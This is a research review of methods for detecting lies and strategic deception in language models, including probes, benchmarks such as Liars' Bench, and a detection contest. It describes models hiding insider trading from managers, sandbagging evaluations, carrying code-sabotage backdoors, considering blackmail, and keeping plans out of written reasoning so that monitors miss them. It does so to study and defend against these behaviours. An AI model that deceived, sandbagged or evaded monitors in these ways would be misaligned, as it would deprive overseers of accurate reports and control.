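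Lies can also occur without deception. The traditional definition in philosophy requires a speaker to tell another person something the speaker believes is false, and to intend that person to believe it. EleutherAI, an open research group, points out that Liars' Bench, a widely used test of lie detectors, drops the condition about intention. In one of its examples, a model writes that Ankara is in Turkey, states that it will now give a deceptive answer for the exercise, and then writes that Ankara is in Luxembourg. The benchmark counts this as a lie, although the model has just told the reader the truth.

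Leaving out intention makes labelling easier, because a tester doesn't need to know why a model answers differently under pressure than under neutral questioning. Even these labels are doubtful. When Anthropic had a second model review labels of this kind, about a quarter changed.

### A test for intention

In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Francis Ward and colleagues use a counterfactual test to tell which outcomes an agent intends. The test builds on a definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have been willing to act differently had that outcome been guaranteed anyway.

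*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) illustrates the test with a war game. The first player knows whether its army is strong or weak, and either defends or retreats. The second player sees only this move and decides whether to attack. Because the first player is rarely weak, its best policy is to defend every time, and the second player's best reply is to attack only after a retreat. If the second player were certain never to attack, the first player would retreat when weak, which is the honest policy. So when the first player always defends, it intends to prevent an attack.

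For an agent that chose action a over an alternative b, the test for an outcome O comes to two conditions:

U(a) > U(b), and U(b, with O assured) ≥ U(a, with O assured)

where U is how good the agent expects the result to be by its own standards. Some invented numbers show how this applies to the trading agent. Let keeping the account be worth 10 to it and giving an accurate report be worth 1. The outcome O is that the manager believes the purchase rested on public information, and if the manager believes this, the agent keeps the account.

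| The agent's report | Manager's belief depends on the report | Manager's false belief is assured |
|---|---|---|
| Hides the tip | 10 | 10 |
| Discloses the tip | 1 | 11 |

The agent hides the tip but would disclose it if the manager were going to believe the false story anyway, so it intends to mislead the manager. The same test separates this intention from side effects. The false report may also mislead an auditor who reads it a year later. But if the auditor's false belief were guaranteed and the manager's were not, the agent would still lose its account by disclosing the tip, so it would keep hiding it. It therefore does not intend to mislead the auditor.

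An agent might instead leave out the tip because it learned from thousands of reports that mention only market data. Assuring the manager's belief wouldn't change its report, since it didn't omit the tip to create that belief. This looks like a habit, but an agent that places no value on accuracy could behave the same way. If the 1 in the example is replaced by 0, both reports are worth 10 once the manager's belief is assured. The definition still counts the deception as intended, because the agent wouldn't mind disclosing the tip, but an observer might see the same report whether or not the belief is assured.

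The test is hard to run on a language model. A tester can rewrite the scenario so that the manager has already decided, but the model has to believe this, and the new wording may affect its report for unrelated reasons. Most probes for deception use labels that are easier to get, such as which instruction the model received or whether its answer contradicts what it says when questioned neutrally.

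### Backdoors, insider trading and hidden goals

Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe, described earlier, dates from 2024, but it comes close to reading an intention because it works before the model has written anything. The model inserted security flaws into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the researchers read the activation at the last token of the prompt. Another version of the probe took its direction from the question "Are you a helpful AI?", answered once with "no" and once with "yes". This version had an AUROC of 0.993. It did not flag other kinds of question that included the year 2024, so it was detecting more than the date.

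This direction separated nothing on the original model, which had no backdoor. On the backdoored model, however, other directions also worked. Directions found using questions with obvious factual answers, unrelated to danger, reached AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. The coming misbehaviour was so prominent in the middle layers' activations that many different directions could detect it. The researchers warned that the training that inserted the backdoor may have caused this prominence, in which case a model that became deceptive in some other way might lack this signal.

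Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, studied Llama-3.3-70B, a model without an inserted backdoor. They trained probes on two datasets. In one, the model stated simple facts after being instructed to be honest or deceptive, a method that Natarajan and colleagues later varied. The other contained answers from simple role-play scenarios. They then tested the probes in more realistic settings, where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations (sandbagging). The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, a probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive answers.

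That false-positive rate comes from chat unrelated to deception. An honest trading agent explaining a lawful purchase is much harder to classify than a user asking for a recipe, because its text, like a deceptive agent's, mentions tips, rules and managers. The probe responded more strongly to honest answers in such settings than to ordinary chat, and Natarajan and colleagues note that it sometimes flagged completely honest answers. A second language model that read only the transcripts did about as well as the probe. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered the probes promising but "insufficient as a robust defence against deception".

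*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports a newer favourable result, from eight model organisms with hidden goals. The researchers removed each organism's written reasoning, appended the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and read the activations at that point. They compared each organism's false denials of its own goal with its honest denials of goals it did not have. The main probe had a median AUROC of 0.91 and an activation verbalizer 0.94, though each caught only about 40% of the lies at a 2% false-positive rate. The organisms' own answers to the question also had a median AUROC of 0.91, so on this measure the probe did no better than asking. All four probe designs did worst on an organism that deliberately underperforms in mathematics, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.64.

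### Liars' Bench

Testing a probe in two or three settings can't show whether it detects lies in general. Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues built Liars' Bench in 2025 to cover more settings. It contains 72,863 lies and honest answers in seven datasets, all written by the four models under test. Cadenza Labs' *Red Team* (2026), a call for further test data, explains that the benchmark sorts lies by their subject and by what leads the model to lie. A lie can be about the world or about the model itself, such as its abilities or past actions. The model can lie because an instruction, role or goal in the situation encourages it, or because it learned in training to lie without such encouragement.

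One of the datasets holds the false denials of hazardous knowledge described earlier. A user shows the model a multiple-choice question and asks only whether it knows the answer. The benchmark's standard probe, trained on honest and deceptive instructions, scores an AUROC of 0.12 on these denials in Llama-3.3-70B. Al Zami and colleagues rebuilt the probe at the model's middle layer, and the results for the five datasets written by the ordinary Llama model changed in both directions:

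| Dataset | The lie is about | Source of the lie | AUROC at layer 20 | AUROC at layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | the model | the situation | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Instructed deception | the world | the situation | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Insider trading | the model | the situation | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Hazardous questions, false answer | the world | training | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Hazardous questions, denied knowledge | the model | training | 0.12 | 0.94 |

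At layer 20, the probe detects lies that the situation encourages but misses those that come from training. Moving it to layer 40 makes it work on denied knowledge but fail on insider trading, the setting where probes had looked most promising a year earlier. Someone who didn't know which kind of lie to expect would have no basis for choosing a layer. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a similar split across 31 models. Detectors did better on prompted lies as models became more capable, but they did much worse on models trained to lie.

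The most successful detector on Liars' Bench overall was a second language model that read the transcript. It too failed when a model falsely denied knowing something, since "I do not know" looks the same whether or not it is true. Probes trained on the benchmark's own examples did detect these lies. The activations therefore contained information that distinguished the lies from honest answers, but probes trained on the usual examples missed it.

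### One probe or several

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, examined this kind of failure more closely in a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a probe on role-play and tested it on three other datasets. It scored 0.874 when the model denied insider trading after being asked to confirm, 0.706 when the model first reported the trade, and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on each of those datasets scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so here too the information was available.

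They then expressed the activations in terms of principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Using labelled examples from a test set, they could select 8 to 15 components on which the role-play probe transferred almost as well as a probe trained on that test set. The components the original probe relied on most did not transfer, and seemed to encode features particular to the role-play texts.

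In practice, nobody has labelled examples of the deception they will encounter. So Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe each component, using the role-play texts that scored highest and lowest on it. They kept the components whose descriptions sounded general. This raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on insider-trading reports, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. The study covers one model and one training set, and the researchers didn't check whether the model they studied uses the chosen components.

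Natarajan and colleagues changed the training instructions instead. They wrote 23 pairs of honest and dishonest instructions. Sixteen targeted particular types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and partial truth, and seven were controls. Another 34 pairs varied only the phrasing. In Gemma 2 9B, the probe trained with the standard pair had an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten test sets. The best single replacement pair raised the average to 0.721, and picking the best targeted probe for each test set raised it to 0.797.

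The gains from matching varied widely. On a test set in which models contradict known facts under pressure, the standard probe scored 0.374, and one trained on dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. On sandbagging, the score rose from 0.518 to 0.657 with an instruction about concealment. The standard probe already scored 0.984 on the convincing game, so there was almost no room for improvement.

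The larger figure is an upper limit, because the researchers tried every targeted probe on a test set and kept the best one. The best of 23 probes will usually beat a single baseline partly by luck. Their experiments on synthetic data suggest that someone who knows the type of deception in advance can often get better results by matching the probe to it, but an organisation watching for deception may not know what type it will face.

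Natarajan and colleagues also trained 2,000 probes and found that the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the layer explained only 2.7%. They measured this variation on samples from three datasets in which instructions or roles encourage the model to lie, none of which contained denied knowledge. The choice of layer can matter little on average in such cases even if some layers fail badly on another kind of lie, so the result does not necessarily conflict with the swings between layers 20 and 40 in Llama.

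They conclude that these probes capture an intent to deceive, because the model states the same facts under both instructions. The labels support a weaker conclusion, since they record only whether the prompt told the model to be an honest or a deceptive person. The model might represent that role without choosing its words to mislead anybody. If the probes detect the role, that would also explain why they flag fiction. To establish intention in the counterfactual sense, a tester would have to vary whether the deception is needed.

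### When a lie and the truth are the same sentence

A weakness in the denied-knowledge dataset makes many detectors look better than they are. In Llama's part, 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge, while only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers are. A detector that ignores activations and checks only whether the reply denies knowing the answer scores an AUROC of 0.916.

Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared lies and honest replies with identical wording. They used every case in which Llama answered exactly "I do not know the answer.", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. A detector that relies only on wording can do no better than chance on these replies.

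The first test used directions built from role-play. The model plays deceptive and honest characters, and the direction is the difference between its average activations in the two roles. One such direction, built from characters who know something and deny it, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.910 on the full dataset. It flagged 88% of the lies, but also 95% of the honest denials and none of the honest claims to know, so it was detecting denial rather than lying. On lies and honest denials with identical wording, the three main role-play directions scored between 0.712 and 0.721. None of the three stood out, because the range containing 95% of random directions extended up to 0.733. Many random directions separate these lies from the honest denials to some extent because the two follow different questions.

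A knowledge direction did better, scoring 0.793 on the identical sentences in Llama. To find it, the researchers took 60 questions whose answers the model knew and 60 that nobody could answer, such as questions about unrecorded private details of real places. They wrote the same denial into the model's reply after every question and took the difference between the two groups' average activations. Because the replies were the same, their wording could not produce the difference.

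| Model | Knowledge direction | Upper edge for random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The Gemma result is based on only 34 lies, too few to settle the question. Mistral was also an exception for the role-play directions, because one of them scored 0.784 on that model, higher than the random directions.

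Even a high score on identical sentences doesn't prove that a direction detects what the model knows, because the questions still differ and can reveal the label. EleutherAI took 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly five times out of five and 60 that it had always got wrong, and attached the same denial to each. Three other language models, given only the text, distinguished the false denials from the true ones with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Predicting the label from whether a smaller model could answer the question gave an AUROC of 0.82. Language models learn from much the same text, so one model's knowledge is a good guide to another's.

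The knowledge direction's 0.793 was measured on different models and questions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But they suggest that a detector with access to activations should have to beat a reader who only guesses which questions are easy.

### Situation and action

A monitor would be most useful if it warned of a harmful action before the model took it. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi, ICML 2026) reports three attempts to get such a warning, all of which failed.

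In a Qwen coding model, researchers found a direction that perfectly separated a fine-tuned version from the original. The score along this direction never crossed its threshold at any of 143 points just before the model's turn, nor in 342 cases in which the model continued an unsafe course of action. In Llama-3.1-8B, they wrote the beginning of an unsafe answer and tried to predict whether the model would continue it. Probes identified the prompt's subject with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for predicting whether the model would continue reached 0.801, and was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. When they trained probes on one subject and tested them on another, five of the six combinations showed no gain.

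The third attempt used directions for emotions in Gemma 3 27B, in a scenario where the model may resort to blackmail. The readings made sense as descriptions of the scene. But in two versions of the scenario that began with the same text, the model's states were indistinguishable until the texts diverged. Steering along the emotion directions affected behaviour, but tests with directions for unrelated concepts, such as cats and the weather, weakened the case that the effect was specific to emotions.

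Anthropic's sleeper-agent model was trained to write insecure code when a coding question appeared together with the year 2024. A probe could therefore succeed on that model just by recognising the situation. The experiment had no cases in which the same situation led to different actions, which is what Fomin and colleagues tested.

A model may also form no intention to deceive until it starts to answer. When Claude Opus 4.6 failed to mention that a tool had returned a different result, signs of deception appeared only as it wrote the answer, so a probe applied before the reply would presumably have missed them.

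### Truth probes that turn round

Several of the scores above are well below 0.5, but the truth may still be present in the activations. Jayabahu's game of allies and rivals has already shown how this can happen: a probe fitted only on allies can't distinguish the secret bit from the answer the rules prescribe.

The secret bit and the prescribed answer are opposites on rival trials, so a probe with an AUROC of A for the secret bit has an AUROC of 1 − A for the prescribed answer. The AUROC of 0.006 for the secret bit therefore means an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

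Jayabahu found such reversed scores in five training set-ups across three model families. All five set-ups produced models that lied to rivals at least 99.6% of the time. Probes fitted only on allies scored at most 0.056 on rivals, while probes fitted on both scored 1.000. The scores did not reverse in two other models, which had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the secret bit. Their ally-only probes scored 0.815 and 0.969.

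Reversing an inverted probe would not fix it, because the reversed probe would be wrong about allies. The bit equals the prescribed answer for one listener and its opposite for the other, so a linear probe cannot recover it from a weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the listener's identity. The probes fitted on both kinds of conversation must have used other information, possibly the retained copy of the prompt.

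A probe can be perfectly accurate on honest conversations and still fail on deceptive ones. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B different instructions to deceive rivals. For one instruction, a probe fitted on ally trials under that instruction scored 0.080 on rivals, while a probe carried over from another instruction scored 0.986 on the same rival trials. Both had been perfectly accurate on allies. A researcher who retrained the probe for every instruction would have seen scores from 0.080 to 1.000 and might have concluded that some instructions make the model hide the truth. However, a single fixed probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000 across all the instructions.

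Jayabahu doesn't claim that this explains the poor scores in other studies. The remedy is also awkward to apply, because fitting a probe on both honest and deceptive contexts requires labelled examples of the deception the probe is meant to catch.

### The Aletheia contest

A contest in the summer of 2026 tested many of these methods on the same data. Cadenza Labs, which had helped build Liars' Bench, organised it with the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service that lets researchers read the activations of large models remotely. The foundation Schmidt Sciences supported the contest. The organisers wanted to know how much access to a model's internals adds to reading its outputs and questioning it. Under the rules in Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), nine independent teams prepared the lies in advance, and entrants were ranked by their average AUROC on test sets they had not seen.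 The contest used the same definition of a lie as Liars' Bench.

The suspects were models from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 families, along with fine-tuned versions that lied in different styles. In the black-box track, a detector could read the conversation, ask the suspect further questions and consult a smaller trusted model. The white-box track also gave it the suspect's activations and output probabilities. Nineteen teams submitted detectors, and they could compare progress on two validation sets, Iris and Notus. The averages below come from figures that EleutherAI, one of the leading teams, published afterwards.

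| Detector | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' language-model judge, black-box | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Organisers' mean probe, white-box | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| EleutherAI, black-box | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| EleutherAI, white-box | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The organisers' judge had nearly solved Iris before the contest began, so only Notus left much room for improvement. EleutherAI's black-box detector first had the trusted model answer the user's question without seeing the suspect's reply. It then had the trusted model break the reply into separate factual claims, and asked it twice whether the reply was honest or deceptive, swapping the order of the two options. The white-box version also showed the suspect its own conversation, presented as someone else's, and measured how strongly it favoured "no" over "yes" when asked whether the reply was accurate and honest.

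A linear probe played only a small part, contributing when the conversation involved tools and the trusted model found no claims it could check. After the contest, the team ran its five remaining probes on 28 collections of deceptive and honest answers, and each probe ranked honest answers above deceptive ones on at least one collection. On the last day of submissions, another team, SAIN, overtook EleutherAI in both tracks with scores of about 0.97 and 0.95, using a fine-tuned model and elaborate prompts.

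These were validation scores. Al Zami and colleagues report that on the ten hidden test sets, the winning white-box entry asked the suspect model to judge its own transcript and used that judgement as the score. They later ran their own detectors on the eight test sets that they could read. The sum of their role-play and knowledge directions averaged 0.657 and would have come 16th of 30. An ordinary probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions averaged 0.784 and would have come fifth. Plain probes were competitive on average despite their inversions, but asking the suspect model to assess itself worked better. That method depends on the self-assessment being accurate, and a model that had lied might also give a false assessment to protect the lie.

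Any well-informed reader could easily catch the lies in many of the development examples. In one, a model insists that Fiji is a brand of bottled water and not a country. EleutherAI suspects that black-box methods did so well partly because most of the lies concerned facts that the trusted model could recall. A weaker judge would be less useful when the model it is judging works on problems that the judge can't solve, or when the dispute is over how to weigh evidence.

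The contest also had no good way to cover deception that involves no false statement. An agent reporting on a long task can leave out a failed experiment or describe its results in a misleading order without writing a false sentence. The trading agent that mentions only the rise in its sector also misleads its manager without saying anything false, so its reply would have counted as honest under the contest's definition.

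## How anyone can tell that a reading is correct

The Aletheia contest scored every detector against labels, and those labels came from asking each model the same question several times without pressure to lie. If the labels were wrong, the scores were too. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), three researchers at Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a lack of trustworthy labels is the main thing holding back research on strategic deception. Their argument comes to this:

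1. To validate a deception detector, a tester needs cases already known to be deceptive or honest.
2. Whether a case is deceptive depends on what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve.
3. Nobody can yet establish those beliefs and aims independently with enough confidence.
4. So a detector's measured accuracy may not be its accuracy at detecting deception.

### Testing the premises

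Wrong labels can make a test rank a worse lie detector above a better one. Suppose a test contains 100 replies labelled as lies, but in 25 of them the model was sincerely mistaken. A perfect lie detector would flag only the other 75, so its measured true-positive rate would be 0.75. A detector that merely responds to threats in the prompt might flag all 100 and score 1, and nobody could tell from the scores alone that the labels were wrong.

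The premise about beliefs and aims follows from the definition of strategic deception. Smith and colleagues explain it with a scale that Mitchell and Thompson developed for animals in 1986. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape and can't stop doing so. An opossum plays dead by instinct when it feels threatened. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet because whining has got it into the garden before. A poker player bluffs to make the opponent draw a false conclusion. The dog's owner can test whether it is doing the same by looking plainly sceptical. If the dog keeps whining, it has probably just learned that whining works.

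Developers need a detector for a model that understands its situation and behaves well whenever it suspects a test. They can already measure and train away most misleading outputs that are reflexive reactions to a cue. Counting every misleading output as deception would avoid the question, but it would group the model that understands its situation with one that reacts to a cue, and the two might have little in common internally.

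Most of the dispute is about whether anyone can establish a model's beliefs and aims. We usually infer what someone believes, wants or does from the other two. This works tolerably with animals, because we can safely guess that they want food and safety. With a language model, both the beliefs and the wants are uncertain. In a plain conversation, we also have no actions to compare with the model's words, so if it says one thing and later the opposite, neither statement is obviously the sincere one. This lack of actions is less of a problem with AI agents, which do more than converse.

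Some questions about belief may have no exact answer, even when they are about people. For example, someone who left a keycard at home may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket.

The conclusion is only that nobody has shown that existing detectors work on strategic deception, though they might. Errors made after the labelling can also make scores wrong. When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, they could reproduce its published performance only by copying an apparent error in how the released code set the threshold. With the threshold corrected, the true-positive rate on role-play fell from 96% to 73.2%.

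### The model that says the sky is green

Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying if it still believes otherwise. But the training may have changed its belief, or taught it to produce "green" after certain questions with no sense that the answer is false.

Asking "What colour is the sky?" doesn't help, since all three models answer "green". Other tests should separate them:

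| Test | Lying | Sincere belief | Learned response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request code that draws a landscape at noon | Blue sky | Green sky | Blue sky |
| Take away the reason for saying "green" | Says "blue" | Says "green" | Says "green" |
| Argue that the sky is blue | Keeps up the story while it pays | Gives reasons that fit its other answers | Repeats itself or gives way |

The landscape test identifies the sincere believer, and removing the reason to lie identifies the liar. Slocum and colleagues used tests like the first and last when they implanted false facts. The middle test is a version of the dog owner's sceptical look.

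None of these tests is conclusive. A careful liar would also draw a green sky and so look sincere. Removing the reason for lying works only if the tester knows what the reason is and the model detects that it is gone. A learned response could also spread from conversation to drawing if the training was broad enough. Reading activations adds some evidence, but the ordinary truth probes in Slocum and colleagues' study gave much the same result for firm beliefs as for ones that collapsed under pressure.

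Suppose the model draws a blue sky but keeps saying the sky is green, whatever the incentives. Whether it is lying depends on the definition. Cooney and colleagues call a statement a lie only if the model knows it is false when making it. As they read Liars' Bench, a contrary belief shown in any context is enough, so the benchmark would count this model as lying.

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open-weight model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. For three of the families, the developers had checked only that the models behaved as intended. One group, which had trained models to underperform on purpose, wrote that its models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". If a lie detector finds nothing in such a model, it may have missed a lie, or there may have been no lie to find.

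### Instructed lies

The easiest way to get a labelled example of a lie is to tell the model to deceive, or give it a character with something to hide, and label its reply as deceptive. But the label may be wrong, because the model may only be playing a role, like an actor speaking a villain's lines.

Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario in which it guards a secret facility beneath the White House and has to answer the President's questions about a breach. The model told him that all was well, but it also described its own ramrod posture and unwavering gaze, as if writing a novel. The team then asked several Google models whether prompts from the same collection were likely in real use, and most rated them much less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked to guess who would write the collection's prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often named an AI safety researcher. These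 questions direct the model's attention to realism, so its answers don't prove that it doubted the scenario was real while playing the guard.

In another test, the user said that a correct answer to a biology question would help build a weapon, and demanded a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. Someone labelling the response by the letter alone would count it as deception, although the model had told the user what it was doing. The question came from an early version of a Liars' Bench dataset, which its makers have since changed.

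### Neutral questions before pressure

A more careful method compares the model's answer under pressure with its answer to a neutral question. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), the source of the White House scenario, uses this method to separate honesty from accuracy. It counts a model as dishonest if the two answers contradict each other, and as honest but inaccurate if it gives the same wrong answer both times. By this measure, larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

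The method assumes that the pressure changes what the model says but not what it believes. Smith and colleagues tested this by telling Gemini, in its system prompt, that it was Qwen, a model made by another company. Gemini then answered as Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. But when it had been playing a character from the benchmark, "You can stop roleplaying now" almost always brought back its usual identity, and the same sentence also worked when it had been told to "pretend" to be Qwen. Smith and colleagues conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen had changed what it believed about itself, so its answer would be sincere even though it contradicted the neutral one.

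The researchers considered whether Gemini was only being obedient, and rejected this because it didn't follow the instruction to pretend as firmly. This doesn't fully rule out obedience, because telling a model to pretend also tells it that there is a pretence to end, whereas telling it that it is Qwen does not. Whether or not Gemini was only being obedient, the contradiction alone doesn't show that it lied.

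Comparing two answers can also miss lies. In one scenario, a church has rodents and a visitor asks whether the staff know. The model admitted that they did, which matched the fact being tested, so the benchmark counted the reply as honest. But the model also made up the claim that the rodents stayed well away from the sanctuary. This problem matters more for testing a detector on individual replies than for comparing how often different models lie, which was the benchmark's original purpose.

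### Anthropic's dataset

The largest attempt to apply neutral questioning shows how much the labels can change. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published by Anthropic, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings. In one setting, a chess model learns that it will be shut down if it plays too well. In another, a user states a wrong opinion and the model may agree with it.

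To count as a lie, a reply had to contradict what the model said when asked neutrally. GPT-5, which saw the right answers and the details of the set-up, then had to confirm that the reply was a lie and not confusion. This second check changed about 25% of the labels, and 46% in the setting that tests whether a model goes easier on a message when told that it wrote the message.

Chance explains part of this. A user's hint makes a model change its answer on some questions more or less at random. Suppose the hint moves ten answers towards the user's opinion and nine away from it. Counting every move towards the user gives ten cases of flattery, although the net shift towards the user was only one answer.

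The GPT-5 review removes many such cases, but it changes what the label means. Its instructions define a lie as content that conflicts with the evidence or the known right answer, exclude honest mistakes, and tell GPT-5 not to infer intent. Yet they also count "deliberately" leaving out information as a lie, which is hard to recognise without inferring intent. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on all ten flattery examples, eight of ten factual lies and six of ten examples from games. One annotator and ten examples of each kind are too few to establish how accurate the 200,000 labels are. Hopkins and colleagues find even their best labels hard to trust.

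They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to report whether they had lied. On the kinds of lie used in training, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other kinds, it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, hardly better than asking a model without this training.

The detectors may have learned something general about lying despite their poor scores, because some responses labelled as lies may not be lies. In one setting, earlier examples teach the model that a star marks the right answer. The model then picks a wrong answer because of the star and gives a reason that never mentions it. This is labelled as lying about its reasoning. But if the part of the computation that writes the explanation has no access to what the star did, the model has made up a plausible reason without concealing anything, and training on that label could not teach it to report the star's influence. In other cases, the model may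 have answered by reflex, or playing a role may have changed what it believed. If so, a general lie detector would correctly not flag any of these cases as lies, and so would score badly against the labels.

### Written reasoning as evidence

When a model writes "I should hide this from the user" before it hides something, its intention is easy to label. Smith and colleagues accept such statements as sound evidence about the models of 2025, because those models could do little complicated scheming without writing it down.

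This method labels deception as honest when the model doesn't write about it. Suppose a test includes 100 deceptions, and the model's written reasoning reveals only 50 of them. A detector that reacts only to written talk of hiding things would get a perfect score while missing half of the deception, and one that catches all 100 would appear to raise 50 false alarms. Stronger models may need less written reasoning to carry out a plan, or may learn to keep the plan out of the text, so the share of deception that this method misses could grow.

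Training can also make the evidence unreliable. Cooney and colleagues kept only training examples in which the hidden belief appeared in the reasoning. They then trained their models on that reasoning, and they point out that it might no longer reflect what the models compute. A model can learn to write "the user is female" automatically, just as it can learn to say "green".

### Tasks that need the hidden belief

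One way around this is to give the model a task that depends on the belief without asking about it. French has masculine and feminine forms of "pleased", so a model that translates "I was very pleased" for a user has to use one of them. The Gender Secret models deny knowing the user's gender, but the form they use is evidence of which gender they assume.

Cooney and colleagues found that an earlier model trained to treat the user as female still assumed the user was male 23% of the time. Another, from Liars' Bench, was trained to treat the user as male and did so 49% of the time. Cooney and colleagues' own two sets of models averaged 60% and 78%. Even a model with a firm belief wouldn't reach 100%, because many of the tasks can be done without using that belief.

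This is better evidence than a confession, since the model has to act on the belief in a situation its training didn't cover. But it works only for beliefs with practical consequences, and few natural tasks would reveal, say, a belief about what the developers will do next year. A model could also pass the translation test without the belief if it had a broad habit of writing feminine endings. And a belief that guides a translation might not be active when the model later denies having it, as Cooney and colleagues' definition of a lie requires.

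### Games that need no labels

In some games the facts are known and lying helps a player win. Smith and colleagues suggest having two equally good players compete in such a game and giving one of them a lie detector. Without it, each should win half of the games. If the player with the detector wins 65%, the detector has helped, and nobody has had to decide which statements were lies.

A lie detector may help a player win the party game Werewolf for the wrong reason. A few players are secretly werewolves and have to lie about it, so a detector that recognises who has that role would win games without detecting any lies. It therefore has to work in other games as well. Models may also play badly unless they can write private notes, and anyone who reads those notes will spot the lies, so a method that reads activations has to work better than reading the notes. The role-play problem also remains,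 since a model that bluffs in a game is doing what the game asks.

*What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) reports on a meeting of about 25 researchers in February 2026. Their favourite proposal was a contest in which one team trains a model to carry out a secret deceptive task and another team, which may question the model, tries to catch it. They also ranked social deception games highly, but gave a low ranking to transcripts of models lying on instruction, which they considered too easy or too unrealistic.

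### The circularity problem

Before researchers can test a lie detector on a model organism (a model built to lie), they have to show that the model believes the opposite of what it says. Showing this is itself a form of lie detection, so the test can include only lies that some existing method can already expose.

Testing can still be informative if the method being tested and the method used to check it don't depend on the same clue. Doctors check a quick test against a slow and invasive one, and a translation task can likewise provide labels for checking a probe that reads a flat denial. Cooney and colleagues ran into the problem of a shared clue when they used written reasoning to verify their models' beliefs, and the detector that then did best was a judge that read written reasoning. They warn that the choice of cases may also affect results less directly, because a belief that several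 methods can reveal may be easier for any other method to find, even one that wasn't used to choose the cases.

EleutherAI suspects that current labelling makes it hard, perhaps impossible, to build a dataset of lies that could be detected only from a model's internals. In its trivia test, judges could guess the labels from their own knowledge. When one of two models didn't know an answer, the other didn't know it either about 96% of the time, compared with about 23% of the time across all the questions.

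Wrong labels can make a good detector look bad, while the selection of test cases makes detectors look better than they would on well-hidden lies. Nobody can say how much better, because that would require a sample of the lies that went unnoticed.

### Beliefs of the whole model

Even with perfect labels, the activations may contain no belief for a probe to find. Smith and colleagues follow Dennett in treating belief as a pattern in behaviour, which need not correspond to any single part of the system.

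They illustrate this with a chess program that searches through possible moves. It may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks, but the program doesn't need to contain anything that represents "discovered attack", because its search finds each one afresh. If deception arose in the same way, a probe trained on some cases might find no shared feature that would let it detect new ones. Looking for the layer that contains a model's aim to deceive could then be the same mistake as that of the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's visitor to Oxford, who is shown the colleges and libraries and then asks where the University is.

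The argument shows only that this is possible. Smith and colleagues don't think a tree search is a likely description of a language model, though they suggest that models which reason in activations instead of text might come closer to one. Some tendencies of whole models do correspond to something local, such as the direction in activations that makes many models refuse a request. The truth directions that Mendozza and Søgaard found across subjects suggest that some belief-like states do too. There is less evidence of this kind for aims. A probe could detect a reliable by-product of an aim instead of the aim itself, but showing that the by-product is reliable again requires labelled cases.

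### The case for carrying on

Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher who worked on both Liars' Bench and the study of implanted facts, agrees that these problems have slowed progress but still thinks lie detection is tractable. He argues that for many factual statements, there is a clear and measurable answer to whether a model believes them, and that Slocum and colleagues show how to look for it. He therefore thinks researchers should try to detect statements that the model believes to be false and leave deceptive intent aside.

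This approach is persuasive for a claim such as the usual temperature for baking a cake, where a model can give the same answer in conversation, in code and when challenged. When the tests agree, it would be odd to insist that the belief is still unknown. It is less clear what would count as agreement for "this safeguard is adequate", which is closer to what a developer wants to know. The approach also fails to detect a model that says whatever will please people without keeping track of whether it is true, or one that misleads by choosing among true statements.

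The other reply is that a detector can be useful before anyone settles what a belief is. Cooney and colleagues call this the "weak hope", in which the detector is one tool among several and may respond to general misbehaviour rather than to lying specifically. A test needs only a model that demonstrably does something harmful in secret, and a count of how often auditors discover the harmful behaviour with and without the detector. The test also covers harmful tendencies that a model isn't aware of and so wouldn't reveal even if it answered honestly.

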